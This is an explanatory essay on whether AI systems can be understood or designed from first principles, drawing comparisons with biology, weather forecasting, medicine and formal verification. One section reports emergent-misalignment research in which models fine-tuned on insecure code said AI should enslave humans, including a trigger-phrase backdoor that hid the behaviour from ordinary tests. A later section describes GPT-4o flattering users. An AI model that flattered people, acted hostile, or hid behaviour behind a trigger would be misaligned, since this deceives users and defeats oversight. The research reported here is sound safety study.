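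Krakauer and colleagues judge the evidence for emergent capabilities in language models to be suggestive but incomplete. One of the better examples is a small network that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello and seemed to have formed an internal representation of the board. If so, a few dozen variables, one for each square, would describe much of the activity inside the network. But other researchers described the same representation as a large collection of separate rules of thumb, and Krakauer and colleagues found only weak evidence that the network used it to choose moves.

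They are more sceptical about emergent intelligence, by which they mean solving many problems economically with a few flexible concepts. In September 2025, they compared the models of the time to a vast collection of calculators. The comparison is about how models solve problems, so newer models' better results don't show whether it is right.

Under Krakauer and colleagues' strict definition, emergence makes a network easier to predict, because researchers who find its emergent variables can predict its behaviour without following every weight. The swap of Texas for California features in Claude 3.5 Haiku is a small example. A network whose behaviour had no simpler description would be harder to predict, and by this definition it would lack emergence.

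### A surprise from insecure code

A widely discussed recent surprise in AI safety came from training an existing model further rather than making a model larger. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming examples in which a user asked for code and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. The examples contained no opinions about people or AI.

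Afterwards, the model gave harmful or hostile answers to questions unrelated to programming. Some said that AI should enslave humans, and others gave dangerous advice to a bored user. On eight questions the researchers selected, about 20% of the model's answers were harmful or hostile, while the original GPT-4o gave no such answers. In the version published in *Nature* in 2026, the rate was as high as 50% for some models.

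In control experiments, training on secure code had no such effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had requested it for a computer security class. So the flawed code alone was not enough, and the apparent intention behind it seems to have mattered. When the researchers trained a model to write insecure code only after a certain trigger phrase, the hostile answers also appeared mainly after that phrase, so ordinary testing could have missed them.

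Researchers found this by experiment and explained some of it later. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a team at OpenAI used a sparse autoencoder to compare GPT-4o's activations before and after harmful training. One feature that became more active was normally associated with quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it in the original model produced harmful answers, and weakening it in the retrained models reduced them. Further training on a few hundred good examples largely restored normal behaviour. The team thinks the model had already learned to represent such characters from ordinary text, and that training on insecure code made it act like one.

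Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) got similar results with bad medical advice, in models as small as half a billion weights. They later trained a model that gave bad medical advice but otherwise behaved well, though they had to penalise changes in its other answers. Without the penalty, training favoured bad behaviour in general, which fitted the examples with a smaller adjustment to the weights. This may explain why gradient descent on a narrow set of examples would change a model's behaviour more broadly.

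The behaviour originally discovered was emergent in the sense that nobody had programmed or predicted it. The later work suggests that it may also be emergent in the strict sense, because one direction in the activations accounts for much of a change in answers across many subjects. Researchers can now measure that direction during training, but they knew to look for it only because someone had already seen the behaviour, just as physicists knew about superconductivity before they could explain it.

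### Is running the system the only way to find out?

*The limited upside of interpretability*, an essay posted online in 2022, argues that this order is unavoidable for advanced AI. It relies on computational irreducibility, which the physicist Stephen Wolfram introduced in the 1980s. A system is computationally irreducible if no simplified model can skip its intermediate steps. Astronomers can calculate the Earth's position far in the future without following it there, but ecologists often cannot work out what an invasive species will do to a lake. The essay argues that an advanced AI system in a complicated environment is likely to be more like the lake. The most efficient way to predict its behaviour would then be to run it in that exact environment, and studying its circuits would not provide a shortcut.

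Wolfram's examples are rows of black and white cells that change step by step. In one, the row starts with a single black cell, and at each step a cell becomes black if exactly one of its two neighbours was black. After 1,024 steps, exactly two cells are black, 1,024 places to either side of the start. We can predict this without running the steps, because the same pattern appears whenever the number of steps is a power of two. In another of Wolfram's rules, a cell whose left neighbour was white becomes black if it or its right neighbour was black, and a cell whose left neighbour was black becomes black only if it and its right neighbour were both white. This rule is hardly more complicated, but its pattern looks random, and Wolfram suspected that there is no comparable shortcut for predicting it.

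The two rules show that irreducibility is possible in very simple systems and hard to recognise from the rules alone. The essay's case that AI is irreducible rests on a resemblance to ecosystems, which is weak evidence. Language models in everyday use also provide evidence against the broadest version of the claim. In speculative decoding, a small model guesses the next few tokens and the large model checks them all at once. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2023) showed that this can make a large model two to three times faster without changing the distribution of its output. It works because the small model, which needs much less computation, often correctly predicts what the large model would write next.

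Weather forecasters succeed by ignoring most of the detail in the atmosphere. Their models divide it into blocks several kilometres across and track a few variables in each, such as temperature, pressure, humidity and wind. Forecasts are useful for a week or more, but beyond about two weeks small errors make the details unpredictable. It is still easy to predict that July in London will be warmer than January. In 2023 Google DeepMind's GraphCast, a neural network trained on past weather, skipped much of the calculation that physicists had been using and produced ten-day forecasts in under a minute. These were mostly more accurate than the forecasts of a leading conventional system.

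Doctors also predict things they can't derive from molecules. Around 1900, Hans Meyer and Charles Ernest Overton independently noticed that anaesthetics that dissolve better in olive oil tend to be stronger. Scientists still disagree about how anaesthetics cause unconsciousness, and the rule has exceptions, but doctors can use it to estimate roughly how much of a new gas a patient would need.

According to the essay, coarse predictions are possible but will probably be reliable only if they are limited in scope. It quotes ecologists who compare the overall mix of trees in a forest, which can be predicted, to the temperature of a gas. One commenter replied that limited predictions can be the important ones. Nobody can say which moves AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, will make without running it, but someone who roughly understands how it works can predict that it will win. Similarly, researchers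 might learn from a model's internals that it checks whether it is being tested, even if they cannot predict any sentence it will write.

An AI system is also much easier to run than an ecosystem, since developers can test thousands of copies before release. Testing works less well if the tests differ from real use, if the model recognises them, or if the behaviour is rare. Testers need about three million independent trials for a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-a-million behaviour at least once, and a popular chatbot can give that many answers within minutes.

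## Does the comparison show that AI cannot be designed from first principles?

Developers wouldn't need millions of trials if they could work out what a model will do before they train it, as engineers usually can for a bridge. People who compare AI with living things often conclude that this is impossible. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that nobody wrote a blueprint for how a neural network performs its tasks, so researchers face a problem like those of the natural sciences. "Neural networks aren't built; they're grown," they write. With the biology filled in, the argument runs like this:

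1. Neural networks come from optimisation, not design.
2. In practice, nobody can derive a trained network's structure from the rule that trained it.
3. People came to understand comparable systems in nature, such as cells and brains, through observation and experiment.
4. Therefore people have to study AI systems through observation and experiment, and cannot design them from first principles.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi themselves argue only for studying networks this way, and don't claim that design is impossible.

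The claim that AI "cannot" be designed from first principles could mean three things. It could mean that nobody knows how to do it yet, just as nobody can yet say what every gene in a bacterium does, though more research may settle that. It could mean that the task is finite but too large to carry out, like checking every possible game of chess. Or it could mean that the task is logically impossible, like writing the square root of two as a fraction of whole numbers. An argument that shows only that designing AI from first principles is impossible in the first sense gives no reason to expect it to stay impossible.

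### How much of engineering is design?

The first premise is true of a network's weights, because training sets them rather than a person. But it overstates the contrast with ordinary engineering. In *Engineering is evolution*, Castle, Stock and Gorochowski (2024) place every design method on a spectrum by how many candidates the designer tests at once and how many rounds of testing the method takes.

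Their example is a promoter, a stretch of DNA that helps to switch on a gene. There are about 10⁶⁰ possible sequences of 100 DNA letters, so nobody could find the best promoter by blind trial and error, although about 10% of random sequences work to some extent. An oracle with complete knowledge would write down the best sequence at the first attempt. Engineers work between these extremes. Aircraft designers, for example, know a great deal of physics but still use wind tunnels and test flights.

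First-principles design therefore requires only that designers know the parts and the laws that govern them well enough to predict roughly how a system will behave, so that they need to build just a few prototypes.

The premise also covers only trained networks. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, combined a very fast search with rules for judging positions that its engineers had largely set by hand. Nobody has had similar success with hand-set rules for recognising photographs or holding a conversation. Even Astra, which can write out the weights of a network that plays Breakout, did badly at writing one that reads handwritten digits.

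### From the training rule to the weights

In principle, the weights follow from the training rule. Anyone who repeats the training with the same code, data and random seed will get the same network, apart from rounding differences between computers. The second premise is therefore about whether anyone can work out the weights without running the whole training calculation.

For the smallest networks there is one. Take the earlier network with two weights in a row, w₁ and w₂, which started from 1 and 0.5 and learned to multiply its input by 1.5. Each small step of training changes w₁ by some multiple of w₂, and changes w₂ by the same multiple of w₁. The squares of the two weights therefore rise or fall by almost exactly the same amount, and the difference between them stays fixed. At the end of training, two equations must hold:

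w₁² − w₂² = 1² − 0.5² = 0.75

w₁ × w₂ = 1.5

The only positive numbers that satisfy both are about 1.39 and 1.08. Training reached the same values, so we can find the trained weights without training the network. Simon and colleagues explain that larger networks also have conserved quantities of this kind, for much the same reason that energy is conserved in physics. However, these quantities are not enough to determine the weights of a large network.

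### Learning mechanics

Simon and colleagues believe that many such results are beginning to form a theory, which they call learning mechanics. They offer five lines of evidence:

- Theorists can solve some simplified networks exactly. If they remove the nonlinear functions from a network, they can calculate the order in which it learns. It picks up the strongest patterns in the data first, and a pattern three times as strong takes roughly a third of the time.
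- Networks become simpler to describe as they approach infinite size. In a layer with infinitely many neurons, theorists can follow the population as a whole and ignore individual neurons, much as the gas laws ignore individual molecules.
- Some measurements obey simple laws. One of them concerns curvature, which limits the learning rate. In the earlier example where the loss was w₁² + 100w₂², the curvature in the direction of w₂ was 200, so the rate had to stay below 2/200, or 0.01. When researchers train real networks on all the data at once, the greatest curvature typically rises until it reaches 2 divided by the learning rate, and then stays close to that value.
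- Researchers can separate the effects of some training settings. If they double both the learning rate and the number of examples used for each update, and make half as many updates, training often follows nearly the same path.
- Different networks behave alike. Besides the similar representations that Huh and colleagues found, image generators with different architectures can produce almost identical pictures from the same random noise.

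Simon and colleagues acknowledge that developers still discover most of their methods by trial and error and theory plays little part in their daily work. Sceptics say that researchers have looked for a theory for decades without success, but Simon and colleagues reply that large, successful networks are recent and give theorists far more to measure. They expect a first-principles account of language models to take considerable time. Until then, they hope for "local theories" of small pieces of the process, and developers already use one to choose learning rates.

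### Tuning a small network to train a large one

Training a large model costs too much for developers to try many learning rates on it. They would like to find the best rate on a small model and reuse it for the large one, but under the usual settings the best rate falls as networks get wider, with more neurons in each layer.

A simplified last layer shows why. Suppose its n neurons have activations h₁, h₂ and so on, and the network's output is a₁h₁ + a₂h₂ + … + aₙhₙ. A gradient step changes each weight a by the learning rate, times that neuron's activation, times an error term that is the same for all of them. The output then changes by

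learning rate × error term × (h₁² + h₂² + … + hₙ²)

If the squares average 1, the sum in brackets is about n. With a learning rate of 0.001 and an error term of 1, a layer of 100 neurons changes its output by 0.1. A layer of 10,000 neurons changes it by 10, which would far overshoot most targets. Dividing the rate by the width prevents this, because a rate of 0.1/n changes the output by 0.1 whatever the width.

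In a real network all the layers change at once, and each type of layer needs its own correction. Greg Yang and colleagues worked out the corrections by asking which ones would keep training stable and useful as the width grew to infinity. Under every workable choice, the network's features either stayed as they were at the start or developed during training. Most tasks require features to develop, and that requirement settled how to scale the settings.

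The rules work well in practice. In a test on language models, the best learning rate fell as width increased, but using the rules kept it nearly constant. In 2022 Yang and colleagues tuned a model with 40 million weights and used the same settings to train one with 6.7 billion. The larger model did better than the published version of GPT-3 of that size. The tuning took about 7% as much computation as training the large model once.

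Here developers used a calculation to learn something useful about a large network before training it, contrary to what the second premise would lead us to expect. The result is narrow, however. Developers still have to find the small model's learning rate by trial, and the rules don't predict which features the large model will learn. Simon and colleagues add that the theory describes infinitely wide networks and doesn't fully explain why the method works so well for real ones.

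### What the theory cannot yet predict

The loss of a language model falls in a regular way as developers add weights, data or computation. If nothing else limits the model, the relationship with the number of weights N is roughly

loss = A / N^α

where A and the exponent α are constants. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI measured an α of about 0.076, which means that ten times as many weights multiply the loss by 0.84 and a thousand times as many multiply it by 0.59. Researchers call such relationships scaling laws. Developers fit the constants to small models and use them to plan large ones.

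Nobody can yet reliably predict the scaling exponent from the data and the architecture. Simon and colleagues admit this and regard predicting it as a decisive test for any theory of scaling. Candidate explanations for its value include the number of dimensions along which the data vary and the superposition of features. The exponent may also depend on details of the architecture and the training method.

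This is a serious gap in the theory but a smaller obstacle to design. Engineers measure the strength of a new alloy and use the number in their formulas without deriving it from atomic physics. A measured exponent can be used the same way, as long as the large model resembles the small ones. However, the loss gives only a rough idea of what a model will be able to do, as the previous section described.

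Simon and colleagues distinguish three levels at which people can study networks: learning mechanics, which they call the physics of deep learning; mechanistic interpretability, its biology; and the study of a model's abilities, personality and goals, its psychology. They expect researchers to need all three, and concede that learning mechanics is too low-level to answer questions about meaning on its own. Even a complete physics of training would not tell a developer how to make a model honest. But learning mechanics might help interpretability researchers by giving them a precise definition of a feature, which they lack.

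There is also reason to doubt that anyone will derive a network's detailed contents from first principles, because those contents depend on the data as well as the training rule. Pomerleau's training rule contained nothing about grass, but his network learned to steer by it because grass grew beside the roads he drove on. Simon and colleagues agree that theorists need an account of the structure in data. They also point out that it is hard to write down a function that tells dogs from cats by pixel brightness, and that people invented deep learning because of this difficulty. Someone who could describe dogs and cats well enough to derive the network's features would hardly need to train it. The second premise therefore probably holds in practice for individual features in tasks like this, though it is already partly false for coarse quantities such as the best learning rate.

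### Did experiment alone explain nature?

The third premise leaves out how much theory biologists have used. In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley measured how the membrane of a squid's giant nerve fibre lets charged particles through at different voltages. They wrote equations that fitted the measurements and used them to calculate that a nerve impulse should travel along the fibre at 18.8 metres per second. The measured speed was 21.2 metres per second. Their equations depended on experiments, but the closeness of the two speeds showed that they had found most of the factors that govern the impulse.

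Synthetic biologists go further and try to build living systems to a specification. If evolved systems were impossible to design with, their field should have made no progress. The 2023 paper *Functional Synthetic Biology* describes a plan by the bioengineer Drew Endy that has guided them. It has four levels: DNA, parts made of DNA, devices made of parts, and systems made of devices. With standard connections between the levels, someone could assemble a system from devices without thinking about the DNA, just as an electronics designer can use a chip without thinking about its transistors.

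Biologists have made plenty of genetic parts, but these often behave differently in a new setting. The neighbouring DNA, the host cell and the growth conditions can all change what a part does. In the words of a critical 2023 article, *Synthetic Biology*, "Cells are not circuit boards." According to *Transfer learning for cross-context prediction of protein expression from 5’UTR sequence* (2024), genetic constructs therefore often fail when researchers first build them and need a lot of adjustment.

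Nielsen, Der and colleagues made genetic circuits more like circuit boards by insulating the parts from the surrounding DNA. Their program Cello, presented in *Genetic circuit design automation* (2016), lets a user describe a circuit in a language that electronics engineers use, then turns the description into a DNA sequence. The researchers built 60 of the designs, with up to 55 parts each, in the bacterium *E. coli* exactly as the program wrote them, and 45 worked correctly. Across all 60, the circuits gave the predicted output for 92% of the input combinations tested.

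A chip manufacturer would not accept those figures, but they show that people can design with biological material when the parts behave the same way wherever they are used. Trained networks don't come with such parts, because training rewards good output without requiring any component to be independent of the others. The curve detectors that Olah and colleagues set by hand and put into an image network are a small exception.

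Castle and colleagues say that bioengineers are still limited to fairly modest systems, mostly in well-studied organisms. They compare the field to mechanical engineering before thermodynamics, when people built machines without the science that now explains them. This comparison suggests that the difficulty is temporary. But they also think some of it will remain however much biologists learn, because organisms keep evolving after they are engineered. That reason doesn't apply to a neural network whose weights stay fixed after training.

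### A cell built without understanding every gene

The J. Craig Venter Institute (JCVI) has come closest to designing a whole organism. JCVI's *First Minimal Synthetic Bacterial Cell* compares a genome to software and says that biologists can now act as software engineers. The institute's cell, JCVI-syn3.0, has 473 genes, fewer than any other organism known to reproduce by itself. When the team announced it in 2016, the specific functions of 149 of those genes were unknown.

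The team could build a cell it did not understand because it started from one that already worked. In 2010 it had made a synthetic copy of the genome of *Mycoplasma mycoides*, a bacterium that infects goats. It then disrupted genes at random to see which ones the cell could do without. It designed and built shorter genomes and checked whether cells with them grew.

*Essential metabolism for a minimal cell* (Breuer, Earnest et al., 2019) explains why testing single genes wasn't enough. When two genes can do the same job, a cell survives the loss of either one but not of both. The team needed three cycles of design and testing to reach JCVI-syn3.0. Redundancy causes the same problem for ablation in language models.

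Even then, the cells grew into irregular threads and bubbles. The researchers put back 19 genes, which produced regular, spherical cells, and named this version JCVI-syn3A. They later identified seven genes that the cell needs to divide normally, five of which had no known function before that work. Elizabeth Strychalski, one of the researchers, said in a JCVI announcement that biologists' capacity to write genomes had "rapidly outpaced our ability to predict phenotype from genotype" (the phenotype is the organism that results). The team had written a version of physicist Richard Feynman's saying "What I cannot create, I do not understand" into the DNA of the 2010 cell, but JCVI-syn3.0 shows that people can create something without understanding it.

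The number of mysterious genes has fallen since 2016, but some remain. Danchin and Fang (2016), in *Unknown unknowns*, argued that biologists could explain many of them by thinking like engineers. They could ask what jobs a cell must do and then look for genes that might do them, rather than wait for an experiment to reveal what a gene does. Researchers have since linked some of the genes to previously overlooked jobs, such as removing damaged proteins and neutralising the toxic by-products of chemical mistakes.

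Mushegian, Yamamoto and colleagues (2026) report in *Minimal organism JCVI-syn3.0, an engineered derivative of Mycoplasma mycoides* that 56 of the cell's 438 proteins still had no known function. The comparable figure for 2016 is about 65, because biologists already had a rough idea then of what the other 84 of the 149 did. Mushegian and colleagues used the proteins' sequences and predicted shapes to suggest functions for 16 of the 56, which would leave 40 if experiments confirm them all.

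Some of the suggestions are puzzling. Several of the proteins resemble toxins and antitoxins that bacteria use in conflicts with viruses and other organisms, but this cell lives in a rich broth where it encounters neither. Others look like enzymes that have lost the parts they need to work, yet the cell dies or grows badly without these proteins.

Biologists can still predict a good deal of the cell's behaviour. University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign's *Team simulates a living cell that grows and divides* describes a simulation from March 2026 that follows JCVI-syn3A through its full 105-minute life cycle. The simulation takes six days to run, and the average length of its cycle is within two minutes of the real one. The researchers averaged over the motions of individual molecules and repeatedly corrected the simulation against experiments, so they did not derive the cell from first principles.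 But they could build the simulation before every gene was understood, just as developers can predict a network's loss before anyone can explain its features.

### Experiments on a formal object

Experiments are still the main way to find out which features and circuits a trained network has learned. But they are needed for a different reason than in the natural sciences. A physicist has to infer the laws from observations, and a biologist has to discover the parts as well. Researchers studying a neural network start with all the laws that govern it and all the numbers in it.

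Ayonrinde and Jaburi call interpretability "the strange science" because of this. Natural scientists observe things and look for mathematics that describes them, whereas interpretability researchers already have the mathematics and "pursue empirical methods to understand formalism". Even these methods may fail. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say interpretability relies on what they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, the conjecture that people can understand the algorithms a network uses when it handles new cases well.

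Because a network is a mathematical function, researchers can also prove theorems about it, and these apply to the actual system as long as the computer runs it correctly. Biologists cannot do this for a mouse, because any description of the mouse might be wrong or incomplete. A large language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible prompts of 1,000 tokens, which is too many to test one by one, but a proof can cover a whole range of inputs at once.

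Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford did this in 2017 for prototype networks that advise drones on how to avoid collisions. Each network had 300 neurons, and each neuron could be on or off, which allows up to about 10⁹⁰ combinations. Their program ruled out large groups of combinations at once. It proved, for example, that most of the networks never output "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is close, straight ahead and approaching.

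### Guarantees without understanding

In 2024 David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues proposed a more ambitious use of proof in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. Their approach has three components. A world model describes mathematically how an AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification in the world the model describes.

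This doesn't require anyone to design the AI system from first principles, or even to understand it. A trained network could propose a plan or write a program, and people would use the result only if it came with a valid proof. Mathematicians similarly accept proofs without knowing how their authors thought of them. The argument from biology therefore has little force against the proposal, because the guarantee would hold even if the argument's second premise is true.

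The main objection is that the real world is hard to specify. Specifications go wrong even for simple programs. If the specification for a program that sorts a list of numbers requires only that the output be in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list meets the specification. The specification must also require the output to contain the same numbers as the input. In the collision-avoidance example, Katz and colleagues could state their requirement because the networks received distances, angles and speeds as numbers. A driverless car that must not hit pedestrians receives images from cameras, and nobody can define "pedestrian" in terms of pixels, for the same reason that nobody can write the function for dogs and cats.

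The world model is also a problem. Proving that an AI-designed drug is harmless would require a model of the human body, and biologists can't yet fully model a bacterium with 473 genes. Even if the proof were flawless, the drug could still do harm through something the model left out.

Dalrymple and colleagues allow for world models that include uncertainty, and many useful guarantees are narrower than a guarantee that a system is harmless. An engineer might prove that a robot arm never exceeds a certain speed, or that a program never reads another user's files. The objection is therefore strong against a general guarantee of safe behaviour but much weaker against guarantees about software, because people wrote both the program and the rules of the machine it runs on.

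AI systems can now write machine-checked proofs, which weakens another objection from critics, that proofs take too much work. Until recently, the evidence for that objection was good. In 2009, Gerwin Klein and colleagues proved that the core of an operating system met its specification, and the whole project took about 20 person-years for 8,700 lines of code. In 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof solved three of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad and wrote its proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. By 2026, AI systems were also producing machine-checked proofs of conjectures that had been open for decades.

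The labour of writing proofs is no longer a good reason to dismiss formal guarantees, at least where someone can state clearly what needs proving. People had to translate the Olympiad problems into Lean by hand before AlphaProof could start, and Lean can check that a proof establishes a statement but not that the statement matches what people meant. For large networks, the property someone wants to prove may also be false, or it may be true but have no proof short enough to find.

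Dalrymple founded a programme called Safeguarded AI at ARIA, a British research funding agency, to develop this approach. Its plans have changed as AI has progressed. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the agency cancelled the part meant to produce a general-purpose workflow for safeguarded AI. The original plan concentrated on controlling physical systems, but in an interview ARIA (2025) described a wider set of tools that would also verify software and hardware. The revised *Safeguarded AI programme thesis* describes fleets of AI agents that would write programs and designs together with their proofs. As a sign of what such agents can do, it cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line scientific program that would have taken a human engineer an estimated 2 to 17 weeks. ARIA plans to demonstrate the tools first in cybersecurity, where a specification can often refer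 to the code alone.

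## If AI is like biology, should it be studied from its parts or from its behaviour?

When nobody can state precisely enough what a system should do, nobody can prove that it does it, so people have to study the system itself. They can't learn where to start from the comparison with biology, because biologists start in different places. A biochemist purifies an enzyme, while an ethologist watches how gulls behave. Researchers who agree that networks resemble organisms have based opposite research plans on that resemblance.

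### Starting from the parts

In *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* (2024), the philosophers Kästner and Crook start from the premise that people should investigate sufficiently complex AI systems "through the same lens as biological organisms". They object that most researchers trying to explain AI develop a separate method for each purpose. One method shows which properties of an input counted most towards a decision, and another shows someone who was refused a loan what would have changed the outcome. These methods are useful, but collecting their results doesn't show how the system works as a whole, just as electrodes on the scalp measure a brain's electrical activity but not its structure.

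Kästner and Crook want researchers to coordinate their methods as life scientists do. Researchers would split what a system does into simpler jobs (decomposition), assign those jobs to parts of the system (localisation), and put the parts back together to see whether they do the jobs (recomposition).

Research on biological clocks shows how these activities fit together. Animals in constant darkness still wake and sleep on a cycle of about a day, so keeping time is separate from responding to light. Biologists suspected that a tiny cluster of cells at the base of the brain kept time in mammals, because hamsters lost their daily rhythm without it. But the rhythm might have depended on the cluster without coming from it, as a radio's sound depends on its power cord. In 1990 Martin Ralph and colleagues tested this by transplanting the cluster between strains of hamsters, one of which had a 20-hour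 cycle. The rhythm came back with the donor's period, which showed that the cluster sets the time.

In 2005, Takao Kondo's group in Japan recomposed the simpler clock of a bacterium. They mixed three of its proteins in a test tube with ATP, the fuel that cells use, and one of the proteins repeated a chemical cycle about every 24 hours for several days.

Kästner and Crook see the same strategy in the work of Olah's team on curve detectors. The circuit runs through five layers and about 50,000 weights, but the team could describe it in a few sentences. Simple stripe detectors feed detectors for rough lines, which feed detectors for lines and early curves, which feed the curve detectors. The version with handwritten weights corresponds to Kondo's test tube. Kästner and Crook call this handwritten version a severe test, one that the hypothesis would very probably have failed if it were false.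 Jonas and Kording had no such test for their microprocessor, because they tried the methods of neuroscience one by one and did not use each result to design the next experiment.

Looking inside a system is supposed to help researchers foresee its failures. CLIP, the OpenAI model with the Spider-Man neuron, would classify an apple as a phone if it had a label reading "phone" on it. Kästner and Crook say that ordinary reliability testing would not have led anyone to expect this, but that it makes sense once researchers know CLIP has neurons that respond to both pictures and written words. They ask readers to imagine a similar weakness in a system that scans airport luggage for weapons.

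Kästner and Crook's examples support a narrower claim than the one they make. Detecting curves is one job in the early layers of an old image network, and nobody has explained how that network works as a whole. The two accept that the research is slow and expensive, and may be worthwhile only where the stakes are high. Critics worry that developers will release new models faster than anyone can analyse the old ones. Kästner and Crook reply that findings may carry over from one model to another. They add that requiring such slow research could give politicians time to react, but this works only if somebody makes developers wait.

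### Starting from the top

In May 2025, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott also compared AI with living things but reached the opposite conclusion. Their AI Frontiers essay, *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, treats neural networks as complex systems, in which huge numbers of parts interact through weak, nonlinear connections. Meteorologists don't follow every molecule in the air, and few psychologists explain a decision by adding up each neuron's contribution. Hendrycks and Hiscott think AI researchers should likewise begin with large-scale patterns.

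They also argue that an explanation short enough for a person to hold in mind is unlikely to capture what an advanced model does. The model's weights take up terabytes, while such an explanation takes up perhaps a kilobyte, about a billionth of a terabyte. If a paragraph were enough, developers could presumably have built a far smaller model. A short description also leaves out the rare cases, where accidents tend to happen.

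Hendrycks and Hiscott then review past interpretability research. Pictures of what activates a neuron looked convincing until researchers found polysemantic neurons. Some saliency maps barely changed when researchers randomised layers of the network. In 2021 researchers found a neuron in the language model BERT that seemed to have a clear meaning, but the pattern vanished when they used a different set of sentences. A DeepMind team spent months in 2023 tracing how Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, did one task, but the explanation became less accurate when the task's format changed slightly. The latest example is DeepMind's retreat from sparse autoencoders. Hendrycks and Hiscott call the returns from this research "roughly nonexistent".

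Interpretability researchers have answers to much of this. A model's size is a strong argument against explaining all of it in a paragraph, but an explanation of one behaviour can be much shorter and still useful. A cardiologist who explains a faulty valve leaves out nearly everything about the patient. A few sentences can sometimes describe 50,000 weights, as with the curve circuit, but they leave out many small weights, so the worry about rare cases remains. Researchers in the field discovered most of the methods' recorded failures themselves by running controls, which is a good sign for their standards but doesn't make the methods work any better.

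Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend representation engineering, which looks for patterns of activity across many neurons that correspond to a concept such as honesty. In its simplest form, a researcher runs a model on prompts that elicit honest answers and on similar prompts that elicit dishonest ones, then computes

v = average activations (honest) − average activations (dishonest)

If the averages are (3, 1) and (1, 2), then v is (2, −1). To make the model more honest, the researcher adds some multiple c of this direction while the model is running:

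new activations = old activations + c × v

Researchers call v a steering vector. Computing it takes minutes and doesn't require knowing which circuits produce the activations. Hendrycks and Hiscott report using such methods to make models more honest and more resistant to attacks.

But their own objection about rare cases applies here too. For a model with 4,096 activations in a layer, v takes up only about 8 kilobytes, so it leaves out much of what the model does about honesty. It may miss a kind of lie that the prompts did not include. The comparison with meteorology also overlooks that forecasters can ignore molecules because physicists had already found that temperature and pressure summarise them well. AI researchers have no equivalent quantities, so they choose concepts from human vocabulary and hope that the model uses them.

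The two camps disagree less than their titles suggest. Kästner and Crook count representation engineering as mechanistic because it looks for working parts of the system, even if those parts are spread over many neurons. Its inventors presented it as an alternative to mechanistic research, but by that they meant the search for circuits. The remaining disagreement is about where to focus effort, particularly whether it is worth tracing a direction like v back to the smaller parts that produce it.

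### Four questions about a behaviour

Ethologists have long had a way to combine the study of an animal's parts with the study of its behaviour. In 1963 Niko Tinbergen, one of the founders of the field, wrote that fully explaining an animal's behaviour means answering four questions: what triggers and controls it, how it develops during the animal's life, how it helps the animal survive, and how it evolved.

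Black-headed gulls, for example, carry broken eggshells away from the nest after their chicks hatch. Tinbergen's group laid out eggs with and without broken shells beside them, and predators found more of the eggs with shells. This explains what the habit is for, but not how a gull recognises a shell. Dissecting a gull's brain, in turn, would not have revealed that crows hunt by looking for white objects.

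Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues applied Tinbergen's scheme to AI in *Machine behaviour*, a 2019 article in Nature. They argued that computer scientists should not be the only people who study what AI systems do, just as physiologists are not the only people who study animals. They proposed a field that would study single machines, groups of machines (such as trading programs that react to one another), and machines and people together. They also warned against treating machines too much like animals or people.

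The flattery problem in ChatGPT shows what the four questions add. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had started to praise users' ideas, including bad ones. To study the mechanism, an interpretability researcher could look for the features responsible. The question about development has a partial answer. OpenAI reported that it had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably weakened other rewards that had kept flattery in check. To ask what the behaviour was for, one has to consider users as well as the model. Users in early trials liked the new version, which helped it get released. The question about evolution is which tendencies the update inherited from earlier versions of the model.

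Someone who examined only the weights would have missed the trials, which on their own made the update look like an improvement. Tinbergen's scheme also overlaps with Simon and colleagues' three levels (the physics, biology and psychology of deep learning), but those levels all concern the network, while Tinbergen's questions about function and evolution include its surroundings.

The scheme doesn't show which question is most urgent, though, and the analogy is loose about how habits spread. A gull's habit spreads because gulls that have it leave more offspring, whereas a chatbot's spreads because people at a company decide to keep it. Those people can change their minds, as OpenAI did within days.

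### Treatments that nobody understood

Doctors often use treatments without knowing how they work. Surgeons began to use ether in 1846, about a century before the first modern randomised trials. They could tell without statistics that it worked, because patients slept through amputations. In 1949 the Australian psychiatrist John Cade reported that lithium calmed patients with mania. Later trials confirmed that it helps, but psychiatrists still don't fully understand why.

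*Stop Demanding Mechanistic Understanding of AI That We Have Never Achieved* (2026) argues that people who require a mechanistic explanation of AI before they trust it apply a double standard, since they accept lithium and anaesthesia without one. Employers also put people in high-stakes jobs based on how they perform, without scanning their brains. The paper proposes that researchers judge every method of understanding AI by how well it predicts what a model will do under four increasingly difficult sets of conditions. The hardest test is whether a method that works on one model also works on another.

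In a pilot on a small Google model, the paper compared a linear probe on the model's activations with predictions from the model's outward behaviour. On unfamiliar kinds of question, the probe did no better than chance, with a Brier score of 0.501, while the behavioural method scored 0.104 (lower is better). The pilot tested only one small model, and a linear probe falls far short of explaining a mechanism. Probes did very well on unfamiliar prompts in DeepMind's experiment on harmful requests, so the result depends on the task, as the paper emphasises. The paper's proposal to compare methods by their predictions is sensible whether or not there is a double standard.

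When doctors don't know how a drug works, they rely on monitoring patients as well as on trResults from trials. The effective dose of lithium is close to a poisonous one, and some early patients died. Doctors made the drug reasonably safe by regularly measuring its level in patients' blood. Anaesthetists likewise watch a patient's breathing and heartbeat throughout an operation. In both cases, they monitor something closely related to the danger and know what to do if the reading is bad.

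*Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) accepts that doctors may use a treatment that passes its trials while others are still working out why it works. But it adds that using something nobody understands makes people less able to anticipate the consequences and correct them. With lithium, this loss has turned out to be tolerable. Whether it is tolerable with AI depends on how far test results apply outside the test.

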